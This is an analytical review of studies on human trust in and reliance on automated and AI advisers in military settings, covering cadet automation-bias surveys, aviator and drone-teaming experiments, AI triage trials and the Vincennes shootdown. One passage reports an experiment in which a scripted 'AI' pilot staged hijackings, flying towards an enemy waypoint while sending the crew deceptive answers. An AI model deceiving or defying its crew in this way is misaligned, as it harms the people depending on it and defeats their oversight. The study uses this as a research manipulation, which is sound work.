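The largest comparison of military and civilian participants is *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilian data came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier survey that used the same task with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn described earlier work on automation bias, including Cummings's 2004 paper on time-critical decision support, as often limited to pilots or otherwise narrow in scope, and they wanted a broader sample.

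Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

After answering, participants usually received advice from a "team member" and could then keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Some advisers were described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and others as still being tested and trained. Which adviser appeared and whether the advice was right were both random. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

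Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the first five test rounds, which were easier. Participants could see enough of the aircraft in these rounds to identify it, so anyone who switched to a wrong answer could have avoided the mistake. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 percent.

In the researchers' statistical model, which adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in AI, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. These are about twice the earlier figures because the model covers only rounds with wrong advice. The earlier figures also count rounds with right advice, in which nobody could make this mistake.

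Even when the advice was wrong, in many rounds it could not make participants switch from a right answer to a wrong one. There were only two possible answers, so if a participant's first answer was wrong, the wrong advice agreed with it. The table gives the rates for each way of counting. The second row assumes that half of the advice was wrong. The third also assumes that first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent.

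| Rounds counted | Cadets who switched to a wrong answer | Civilians who switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Only those with wrong advice | 20 of about 258 (8%) | 143 of about 796 (18%) |
| Only those where wrong advice contradicted a right answer | 20 of about 199 (10%) | 143 of about 414 (35%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, however the rounds are counted. The size of the difference is uncertain because the cadets made this mistake only 20 times. In the model, their odds of making it were 61 percent lower than the civilians', with a 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 81 percent lower.

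### Did cadets reject good advice as often as civilians?

According to Kahn and colleagues, cadets and civilians were equally prone to algorithm aversion. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. The researchers inferred that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice.

These percentages probably don't measure what they appear to. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, rejecting correct advice in 45 percent of all rounds would mean that both groups rejected about 90 percent of the correct recommendations, which is hard to believe.

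This is probably because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. If a cadet answered "enemy", the AI gave the same answer, and the cadet kept it, the cadet would count as rejecting correct advice. The number of rounds in the analysis suggests that it included such cases. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four out of nine rounds should have had AI advice, which makes about 524. The analysis included 516. For the civilians, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the analysis included 1,592.

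If first answers were again as accurate as during practice, the AI's correct advice would have matched the cadet's first answer in about 199 of 258 rounds, leaving about 59 disagreements. Cadets would have rejected the advice in only about 30 of those, rather than the 229 rejections counted. Civilians would have rejected it in about 304 of 382 disagreements.

| When correct advice contradicted the first answer | Cadets | Civilians |
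|---|---|---|
| Estimated disagreements | 59 | 382 |
| Estimated rejections | 30 (51%) | 304 (80%) |

On this estimate, cadets were much better than civilians at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. The exact figures are unreliable because people may have been more or less accurate in the timed rounds than in practice. But the calculation shows that two groups with nearly equal percentages could still differ greatly in how well they tell good advice from bad.

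Kahn and colleagues warn that people may keep their answer because they are confident in it, not necessarily because they distrust the AI. Their experiment also can't detect errors of omission. When no advice came, the round ended with the first answer, so participants had no chance to show whether they would act without a prompt. Failing to step in is the more important error for a crew supervising a weapon in automatic mode.

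### The effect of seven seconds or ten

The experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of time pressure, even though participants had very little time. Both papers combine the time limit and the hidden features into a single difficulty level, and the harder rounds always came last. In the full sample of about 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found that participants changed their answers 3 to 4 percentage points more often in harder rounds. Participants may have done so because they had less time, could see less of the aircraft, or were getting tired or bored.

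Time pressure and target uncertainty can have different effects. In *Effect of Time Pressure and Target Uncertainty on Human Operator Performance*, Liu, Peterson and colleagues (2016) varied them separately in a simulation of an autonomous drone. Operators mainly identified images but also handled other events as side tasks. Time pressure affected how heavy the workload felt and how well people did the side tasks, while target uncertainty affected the main task. The two also interacted, so their combined effect could not be predicted from their separate effects alone. Liu and colleagues reported performance and workload, not reliance, but the aircraft task would need their design to separate the effects of time pressure and uncertainty.

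The comparison between cadets and civilians also cannot show whether time pressure made either group more likely to follow wrong advice. Neither group did the test rounds without a time limit, and the comparison uses only the easier rounds, which the papers' descriptions suggest all allowed 10 seconds.

The time limit applied to the first identification, and neither paper mentions a limit on deciding whether to accept the advice. Limiting that second step could have a different effect, as it did in Cao, Gomez and Huang's experiments. A missile crew has to complete both steps within the same time limit, so if it spends eight of its ten seconds forming a view, it has two left to weigh the software's advice.

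### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about warfighting, decisions and AI made the cadets' reliance better calibrated, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets also differed from the civilians in ways unrelated to their training.

The cadets were much better at identifying aircraft than the civilians, who averaged 52 percent during practice, with no time limit and with feedback after every round. Guessing would have given about 50 percent, so many of the civilians must have been guessing. The AI was also right about half the time, so a guesser who adopted its answer lost no accuracy on average. A cadet who was right 77 percent of the time had much more to lose by switching. The cadets may therefore have resisted the AI because they could identify aircraft rather than because they understood AI.

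Horowitz and Kahn's results from the full sample support this explanation. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for people who got none right. This fits the theory that self-confidence makes people less likely to hand a task to a machine. The model that compares cadets with civilians adjusts for practice scores, and the cadets still did better. But five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment can't fully remove the effect of skill.

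The two groups may also have differed in effort. The director of a compulsory course invited 529 cadets by email, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 45 percent completed the survey. These volunteers may have been unusually keen. Some of the civilians seem not to have been trying, judging by their practice scores.

In the model, neither trust in AI nor an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Cadets scored 0.41 on the index and civilians 0.25. Kahn and colleagues also draw on Horowitz and Kahn's finding that, in the full sample, people with middling scores on the index relied on AI most. The estimated chance of switching answers was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for people with the most. These figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones,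 so they do not establish that knowledgeable people make fewer mistakes with AI.

The two groups also took the survey about three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. By then, many more people had used AI tools and seen them go wrong. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter much, because identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI is still at an early stage. The cadets were clearly more sceptical, though. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Military education could have caused this difference, but so could three years of experience with chatbots. Surveying a new group of civilians in 2025 would have helped to separate these explanations.

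One result does look like the effect of a particular habit. Cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6 percent of the time when it had not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. Civilians hardly responded to the testing statement, with rates of 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (All these rates are about half of those in the paper's own summary of the data, so the contrast is more dependable than the levels.)

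Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' greater confidence in well-tested systems as a sign of good calibration, since such systems deserve more confidence. In the experiment, however, chance decided whether the advice was right, whatever the adviser's record, so the cadets gained nothing from this habit. It would probably help them with real equipment, provided that the tests resembled the conditions of use.

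Finally, mistakes in this experiment had no consequences for anyone. The cadets were about 23 years old, had not yet been commissioned as officers and were answering a 12-minute survey. Their results are encouraging about how calm, educated beginners behave, but they don't establish how the same people would behave after years of using a system that had nearly always been right, or after it had failed in an attack.

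### Stated trust and actual use

Many studies of soldiers' trust in machines rely on questionnaires, so it matters whether the answers predict what soldiers do. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested this at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory with 17 Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours.

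Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes each on a simulator that imitates the demands of flying. They had to simultaneously track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications. They could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time, and the software prompted them to do so if their performance on a task slipped. The automation was about 90 percent reliable in two trials and about 70 percent reliable in the other two. The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation before they started, and another about their trust in this system after each trial.

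Aviators who were more trusting in general also said they trusted this system more (p = 0.047). But neither questionnaire predicted how long they used the automation, how often they turned it on unprompted or whether they accepted a prompt. The task was a much better guide to unprompted use:

| Task | Trials in which the aviator turned on automation unprompted |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 (87%) |
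| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| Monitoring systems | 24 of 68 (35%) |

The aviators handed over the tasks that needed constant adjustment and mostly kept the others. Workload predicted whether they accepted a prompt, with an average rating of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. Ranes and colleagues see this as a practical way to save attention. Since prompts appeared only when performance was slipping, busy aviators may also have accepted because they did need help.

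The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable. This may have been reasonable, even though it looks like poor calibration. Scores rose by about one point for every extra 10 percent of the time that automation was on, so even the less reliable version may have been better than doing everything by hand. Five minutes also gave the aviators little time to learn how reliable the system was. Using the automation didn't make the work feel any easier, perhaps because they kept watching it.

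The study had only 17 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. A simple correlation between each person's questionnaire score and their use of automation would have to be at least about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The questionnaires predicted use poorly in this setting, but trust may still have influenced it. Participants had a heavy workload but faced no threat or deliberately induced stress.

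Daly, by contrast, found a strong correlation of 0.68 between trust in the software and use of it. The difference may come from the warning that half of his participants read. The warning lowered both trust and use, which would produce a correlation across the whole sample even if more trusting participants did not use the software more than others who had read the same briefing. Questionnaires may be useful for detecting the effect of alarming news about a system but a poor way to predict which of two equally informed operators will use it.

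The aircraft surveys also give little reason to think that stated trust predicts behaviour. Trust didn't predict who followed wrong advice, and the researchers found no clear, simple link between trust and switching. Horowitz and Kahn write that people with more positive attitudes to AI were more likely to take its advice. But the coefficient for attitudes to AI in their regressions is negative, which would mean the opposite unless higher scores stand for more negative attitudes. In their graphs, the relationship is not a straight line. The questions may be part of the problem, because they were about whether AI in general is exciting, sinister or dangerous, and someone can find AI sinister and still think that a program is good at recognising tails and wing tips.

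The same caution applies to surveys of officers. Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which participants judged a series of imaginary options whose features varied at random, to show which features affected their judgments. Kahn and colleagues cite it and an earlier survey of cadets by Lushenko and Sparrow as evidence that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Such answers could help predict which systems officers will support when they have time to think. An officer with a crowded screen may still accept recommendations from a system he would have opposed in a survey, as Daly's participants did with software they had been warned about.

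## Studies of soldiers and machines working as teams

In the experiments so far, one person accepted or rejected a machine's help. Crew members also pass on warnings and complain to each other about equipment. A soldier may stop relying on a machine because of something a teammate said, or because a different machine failed. Researchers study this by recording who sends information to whom and asking people how much they trust each teammate.

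### Who tells whom what when systems fail

*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment in which 60 people, working in pairs, photographed targets with a simulated drone. In each pair, a navigator planned the route and a photographer operated the camera. They believed the drone's pilot was an AI, but it was an experimenter in another room following a script. All three communicated by text chat. The participants were 18 to 33 years old, and each session lasted about seven hours.

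The first of the five missions went normally. In each of the other four, the experimenters introduced two failures. Some affected the equipment; for example, screens lost flight data or slowly shut down. Others affected the supposed AI, which stopped responding properly to messages or, in a staged hijacking, flew to an enemy waypoint while sending the crew deceptive answers. Participants rated their trust in each teammate on a five-point scale after the first and last missions.

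The researchers also counted how often people sent a teammate useful information without being asked, which they call "anticipatory pushing". For example, a navigator might tell the pilot the altitude limits at the next waypoint before the pilot needed them. According to the paper's abstract, when systems failed, trust and unprompted messages increased between the humans and decreased between the humans and the AI.

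The results support only part of this. *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust* (Bhatti, 2021), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives figures for 28 of the teams, split by the training they received. The following averages combine the training groups, and the message counts appear to be per mission.

| From and to | Unprompted messages, normal | Unprompted messages, with failures | Trust, normal | Trust, with failures |
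|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator to AI pilot | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.18 | 3.04 |
| Photographer to AI pilot | 0 | 0.2 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| Navigator to photographer | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.26 | 3.54 |
| Photographer to navigator | 0 | 0.4 | 3.54 | 3.58 |

People sent the AI more unprompted messages when systems failed, not fewer. The AI sent none in either condition because its script didn't allow it to. Only trust in the AI fell, and not by much. Trust between the humans rose noticeably in one direction, from navigator to photographer. (One sentence in the paper's results reports a fall for this pair, but the thesis's figures show a rise.)

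During the failures, navigators sent nearly twice as many unprompted messages to the AI as to the photographer, although they trusted the AI less. The pilot could not fly without the route, which often only the navigator could supply. Bhatti had hoped to use such messages to measure trust, but the simple correlations between messages and trust among the humans ranged from −0.02 to 0.17, and none was significant. A more complicated statistical model showed a link in the missions with failures. People may keep talking to a machine they distrust, just as they may keep relying on one, because the task requires it.

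Trust in the AI fell mostly in the ten teams that had received ordinary training, where photographers' trust dropped from 3.40 to 2.56. Another group had learned during training that the AI was still in development and sometimes malfunctioned, and that they should persist when it did. Trust barely changed among that group's photographers, from 3.23 to 3.22. A failure may therefore damage trust less if people expect it. But neither paper tests the difference between the groups, and each group included only nine or ten analysed teams.

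It was reasonable for participants to trust the AI less after it had ignored their messages and flown towards the enemy, so the fall in trust may show good calibration rather than prejudice against machines. It is also hard to say what caused the changes, because the normal mission always came first and the humans may have grown to trust each other just by working together for several hours. The trust ratings cover all the failures together, so the effect of a misbehaving AI can't be separated from that of a blank screen. The failures gave participants more to do but didn't put them in danger.

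Related experiments, some by the same researchers, suggest other influences. Bhatti and colleagues cite one in which teams with moderate trust in an AI teammate recovered from its failures better than teams with very little or very much. They also cite one in which people stopped volunteering information when their synthetic teammate stopped doing so. The scripted pilot's silence may therefore have affected the teams, although they sent more messages themselves. The subject-matter experts surveyed for *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) wanted an AI teammate to give people critical alerts and accept guidance as conditions changed, and said that actions that surprised or confused the team would harm trust. The scripted pilot gave no alerts, and its actions in the hijackings were very surprising.

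### Supervising four drones

A machine that takes over part of a task can also change how stressed the person is. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues measured this in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), using a simulation in which one person worked with four drones to find a safe route for a convoy. The drones flew themselves and photographed soldiers on the ground, who then had to be labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral. The results cover 41 people, mostly young adults with little or no drone experience. Each completed four five-minute missions, with a different division of labour each time.

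| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How each target got its label | The person chose it | The software suggested one and the person chose | The software filled one in and the person confirmed or changed it | The software entered one and the person could change it |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
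| Workload score | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| People who chose the wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants felt less distressed, had a lower workload and identified more targets with the consent and veto settings than with the other two. Advice alone didn't help, apparently because participants still had to examine each picture and select the label themselves. This fits the earlier argument that people gain little from a machine if using it takes as much effort as doing the work by hand.

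The benefit came with less checking of the drones' work. In each mission, the drones missed two targets and, except in the manual setting, mislabelled two others. Participants corrected the fewest wrong labels and found the fewest missed targets in the veto setting. The paper gives the number of targets as 24 in one place and 26 in another. If it was 26 and the score counts all of them, the drones alone would have got 22 right, or 85 percent. A score of 88.5 percent would then mean 23 right, so the person supervising the drones corrected only about one error and left three. Crews supervising autonomous weapons could also leave errors uncorrected.

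Stated trust did not differ significantly between the settings (p = 0.262). The researchers had planned to treat photographs that participants took by hand as a sign of distrust. Participants took the most photographs in the advice setting, but Rebensky and colleagues acknowledge that someone busy labelling every target has less time to take them. They also excluded six people whose trust ratings or photograph counts were far from the average, so the results leave out some of the participants with the strongest opinions of the drones.

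The experiment measured stress but didn't try to cause it, so it can't show how a frightened operator would use each setting. It does suggest that stress and reliance can affect each other. If jamming forced an operator to go back to labelling targets by hand, the extra work could add to the stress of the attack.

### When one drone fails

An operator with several drones also has to decide whether one drone's failure is a reason to trust the others less. In 2009, Keller and Rice found that errors by unreliable aids lowered people's trust in other aids that were working well. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper distinguish two possible responses: judging each machine on its own record, or letting one machine's errors lower trust in the whole system.

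*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Lyons, Mator and colleagues with thirteen experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone made an error, which Mator and Piper describe as falling behind in formation and then correcting itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error, after which an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to attack an important ground target.

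The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three, although it increased their mental workload. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that their capabilities differed had no clear effect either. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers needed to repeat the study. With only thirteen pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest fall in trust. The task also made it easy to blame the right drone, because the error was visible and the manager identified it if the pilot did not, whereas an operator who loses contact with a drone in combat may never learn why.

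It isn't always a mistake to trust the other drones less. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new software update contains a serious bug. With the bug, each drone would fail on half of its missions, and without it, on 2 percent. Before any of them fly, the chance that a given drone will fail is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116

or about 12 percent. If the first drone fails, the chance that the update has the bug rises to 0.1 / 0.116, or 86 percent. The chance that the second drone will fail is then

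0.86 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.02 = 0.43

or 43 percent. The operator should now trust the second drone much less, even though it has done nothing wrong. If the first drone had instead failed because shrapnel hit its propeller, the second would be as reliable as before. Jamming is more like the bug, since it can affect every drone in the area. To judge whether distrust has spread too far, a researcher therefore needs to know whether the machines could share the fault, and whether the operator had any way to find out.

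Removing faulty robots from a swarm can restore people's trust in it if they have noticed the problem. In *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020), people watched a simulated swarm in three scenarios. In the first, they correctly judged whether faulty robots were affecting the swarm only 55 percent of the time, and they trusted a repaired swarm about as much as a faulty one. In the other two, they judged correctly 96 and 89 percent of the time and trusted the repaired swarm more than the faulty one.

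### Live fire at Fort Carson

In 2020, a platoon of US soldiers tested armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, firing live ammunition. The soldiers controlled the robots from inside modified armoured vehicles. Each robot had a gunner and an operator, who drove it. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports gunnery scores for four robot crews, along with questionnaires, discussions after the exercises and recordings of what the crews said.

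The crews generally shot well, qualifying in 23 of 28 engagements. Each crew had seven engagements and needed at least 70 out of 100 points to qualify in each. The least experienced crew accounted for four of the five failures because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

Their trust in the robots was low, especially among the operators. On a scale from 1 to 7, soldiers rated how far they agreed with statements about the vehicle:

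| Statement about the vehicle | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Safe | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Trustworthy | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Autonomous capability | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The operators also gave the vehicles' cameras and other sensing systems an average trust rating of 26 out of 100, compared with 51 from the gunners.

The soldiers could score well despite their low trust because they did many tasks by hand, even after substantial training. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the autonomous functions worked. The soldiers had practical reasons to be cautious, since the equipment was at an early stage of development, displays had technical problems, and the robots' speed was limited in autonomous mode for safety. Brewer and colleagues don't compare the soldiers' decisions with each function's reliability, so it is unclear whether the soldiers' trust was well calibrated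 or they rejected functions that would have helped them.

The gunners rated the robots' autonomous driving poorly although they hadn't used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators' opinions may have influenced the gunners. They might also have formed their own view by watching the vehicle struggle. With so few soldiers, one or two unusual ratings could change an average considerably. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to ask gunners for their opinion before and after they talked to the operator.

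*TIP* (2023), a mathematical model of trust in teams with several people and robots, describes how such influence might work. It gives each person an expected level of trust in a robot:

expected trust = α / (α + β)

In this model, α grows with good experiences of the robot and β with bad ones. A gunner with an α of 8 and a β of 2 has an expected trust of 8/10, or 0.8. When the operator reports a different level of trust, the gunner compares it with his own and treats the report as indirect experience. If a very negative report counted as much as two bad experiences, β would rise to 4 and expected trust would fall to 8/12, or 0.67, although the robot had done nothing new. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully and as a single number. A frightened crew is more likely to hear a curse or a shouted warning than a number, and a junior soldier may not want to contradict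 a senior one.

Brewer and colleagues also analysed what the crews said during four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", usually made up 6 to 8 percent of the crews' speech, but only about 4 percent in the lowest-scoring run. The researchers suggest that such words may indicate how well a team is working. But a crew that finds fewer targets has less to say about seeing them, so poor performance may have caused the difference in speech. Counting words also doesn't show whether crew members listened to each other. That matters in cases such as the US cruiser Gettysburg's shootdown of a friendly jet, which raised questions about crew cohesion and unheard warnings.

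### Attachment to robots

Soldiers' attachment to a machine and their trust that it will work can each exist without the other. A soldier may be fond of a robot that breaks down every week, for example. Attachment could affect decisions by making the loss of the robot seem worse, which would change how much weight an error gets in the firing threshold described earlier.

Carpenter interviewed bomb disposal personnel about their robots. Interviews are a good way to learn how operators feel about a machine, but what they say may not match how they use it on a call-out. To test whether attachment changes a tactical decision, researchers could compare operators using a robot they had worked with for a year to operators using an identical one that was new to them. If the first group took longer to send their robot towards a bomb, attachment might be the reason. Both groups would need to be able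 to get a replacement equally quickly, since an operator with only one robot has good reason to protect it. The effect would be most serious if a person approached the bomb instead.

Attachment might also make people rely on a machine more. Bhatti and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Nass, Fogg and Moon in which people who depended on a computer for a task saw it as friendlier and more cooperative, and thought its information was better. But people don't always see such machines as teammates. In Rebensky and colleagues' experiment, between 10 and 20 percent of participants in each setting skipped the question about how well the team coordinated, far more than skipped any other question. People have little chance to grow attached to a simulated drone in five minutes. Crews in Ukraine who have depended on the same ground robot or drone under fire would be much better able to say whether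 they had ever taken a risk to save it.

### Delegating triage

Another reason to trust a teammate is that the teammate would make the same choices. The US military research agency DARPA runs a programme called In the Moment, which is investigating whether medics are more willing to delegate triage (deciding whom to treat first) to an AI that decides as they would. Its researchers measure how much weight each medic gives to certain considerations, then adjust an AI to make decisions in a similar way. For example, "merit focus" is how much a medic considers whether patients were to blame for what happened, and "affiliation focus" is how much a medic favours patients from their own military unit.

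In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used DARPA's methods in a trial at Colchester and Brize Norton. The airborne forces website ParaData reports that 16 Medical Regiment took part. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, the medics first worked through scenarios at a desk and then treated simulated mass casualties in virtual reality. They then reviewed another "medic's" decisions and said whether they would delegate to it. The other "medic" was an AI whose priorities either matched or differed from theirs, and they learned it was an AI only afterwards. Dstl's account gives no results, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* says analysis was still under way.

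*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports on 64 American military medical personnel in the same programme, most of them combat medics. Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Given a choice between an AI adjusted to their priorities and an unadjusted one, they chose the adjusted one 85 percent of the time.

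These two results are compatible. If nearly everyone slightly prefers one option, nearly everyone will choose it. The 85 percent figure comes from a choice between two AIs, so it doesn't measure how many medics would have delegated to either one if they could have kept the decision themselves or given it to a colleague.

An AI can share a medic's priorities without being reliable. The scenarios deliberately had no correct answer, so they can't show whether the medics' trust was well calibrated. A medic who tends to treat soldiers from his own unit first may trust an AI that does the same, but his commander or the other patients might object. With many casualties, the AI could apply that preference in far more decisions than one medic could make.

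Hiding the AI's identity helped the British researchers study the effect of shared priorities separately from the medics' opinions of AI. But the trial therefore measured willingness to delegate to what participants thought was another medic. In real use, medics would know it was software, and some might refuse to delegate to it whatever its priorities.

The medics in the British trial could also examine the AI's decisions before judging it. Neither Dstl nor McVay and colleagues mention a time limit on this step. A medic with twenty casualties may have to delegate before seeing any of the AI's decisions and rely on its reputation or a colleague's opinion. This will matter more if the programme succeeds. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of DARPA's contractors, the second phase began in April 2025 and aims to let people delegate high-stakes decisions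 to AI without supervising them.

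## Investigations of air defence shootdowns

Investigators can study how far crews relied on their equipment in mortal danger, a condition experimenters can't impose. But they can usually do so only after something has gone wrong.

In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner they believed was diving to attack, although the ship's equipment showed it climbing. In 2003, Army Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified. In 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired on two returning American jets while the sailors on watch did not know that the ship's identification equipment was failing.

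### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes and a smaller American warship were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The plane headed towards the ships, and about seven minutes after takeoff, missiles from the Vincennes destroyed it, killing about 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

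| Time | Distance | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | A new track from Bandar Abbas | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 feet | The ship sent its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reported a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | The ship told its headquarters that an F-14 was approaching |
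| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet | The captain's adviser began to hear that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet | The ship launched two missiles |

The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with a real reading on a screen. Aircraft can answer a friend-or-foe query in several modes, and Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, which any aircraft can use. But the identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner's track as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device that displayed the replies did not follow a selected track automatically, so it was still picking up replies from around the airport. Fogarty thought the Mode II reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there,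 because the weather that day carried signals unusually far.

The ship's main computer never linked the Mode II reply to the airliner, but the supervisor's report still went out over the voice circuits, and an operator labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens used by the captain. When an officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the "F-14" label stayed on the screens.

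The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a sailor whose own display showed the aircraft's altitude. The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then reported that it was descending. He spoke whenever the crowded voice circuit was free because he worried that the officers had forgotten about the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Three others on watch also believed it was descending, though they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

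The captain's main air defence adviser passed these reports on without looking at his own console, which would have shown him at once that the aircraft was climbing. He testified that he had worked with the people concerned, knew them to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". The captain didn't check either. His screen was set to show the gunboats, the large screens could not show altitude as it changed, and he normally left the detailed displays to operators better trained to read them.

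The captain had also removed a safeguard by moving his best air defence officer to the adviser's seat, which left an inexperienced officer in charge of the ship's own air defence team. The coordinator considered this officer a weak leader and took the lead himself.

### Stress and expectation on the Vincennes

The captain first heard of a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment to the floor. The first report that the aircraft was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided.

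The captain had told headquarters that he would engage at 20 miles, but he waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. At the aircraft's speed, this delay lasted about a minute and a half. The warnings continued during that time, but the false descent reports also had time to reach him.

Because the testimony did not match the tapes, Fogarty asked for help from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearing had closed. Drawing on their advice, he wrote that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". He also used the phrase "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator, once convinced that an F-14 was attacking, unconsciously made the evidence fit that belief. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, found this the most reasonable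 explanation and added fatigue as another cause.

Attributing the error to stress remains a judgement made afterwards, since nobody had measured the crew's stress. Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the coordinator may have called out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and listeners may have taken the number for its altitude. In that case, the display was right and he read it correctly, but listeners misunderstood him over a noisy circuit. Or he may have misread the display and swapped the two numbers. Stress could make any of these mistakes more likely, but it would contribute to each in a different way.

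Stress is also hard to separate from expectation. The crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and that intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4th of July. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate Stark the year before. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region had challenged unidentified contacts by radio 150 times. In 125 of those cases the contact was an Iranian military aircraft, and in only 2 was it an airliner.

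Those figures could easily mislead a crew, because ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, while at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July. But a calm crew with the same briefings might also have expected a fighter, so the Vincennes case can't establish whether stress makes people rely more on their expectations in battle. Stress did not have that effect in Trapp and Vilares's simple laboratory task.

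Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been "pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that the captain would have had to treat an unidentified and possibly hostile aircraft the same way as an F-14. Crowe thought the captain's firing threshold was low enough that correct information might not have saved the airliner. Fogarty, however, wrote that if the captain had relied only on the ship's computer system, he might not have fired.

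### Did Aegis identify the aircraft as an airliner?

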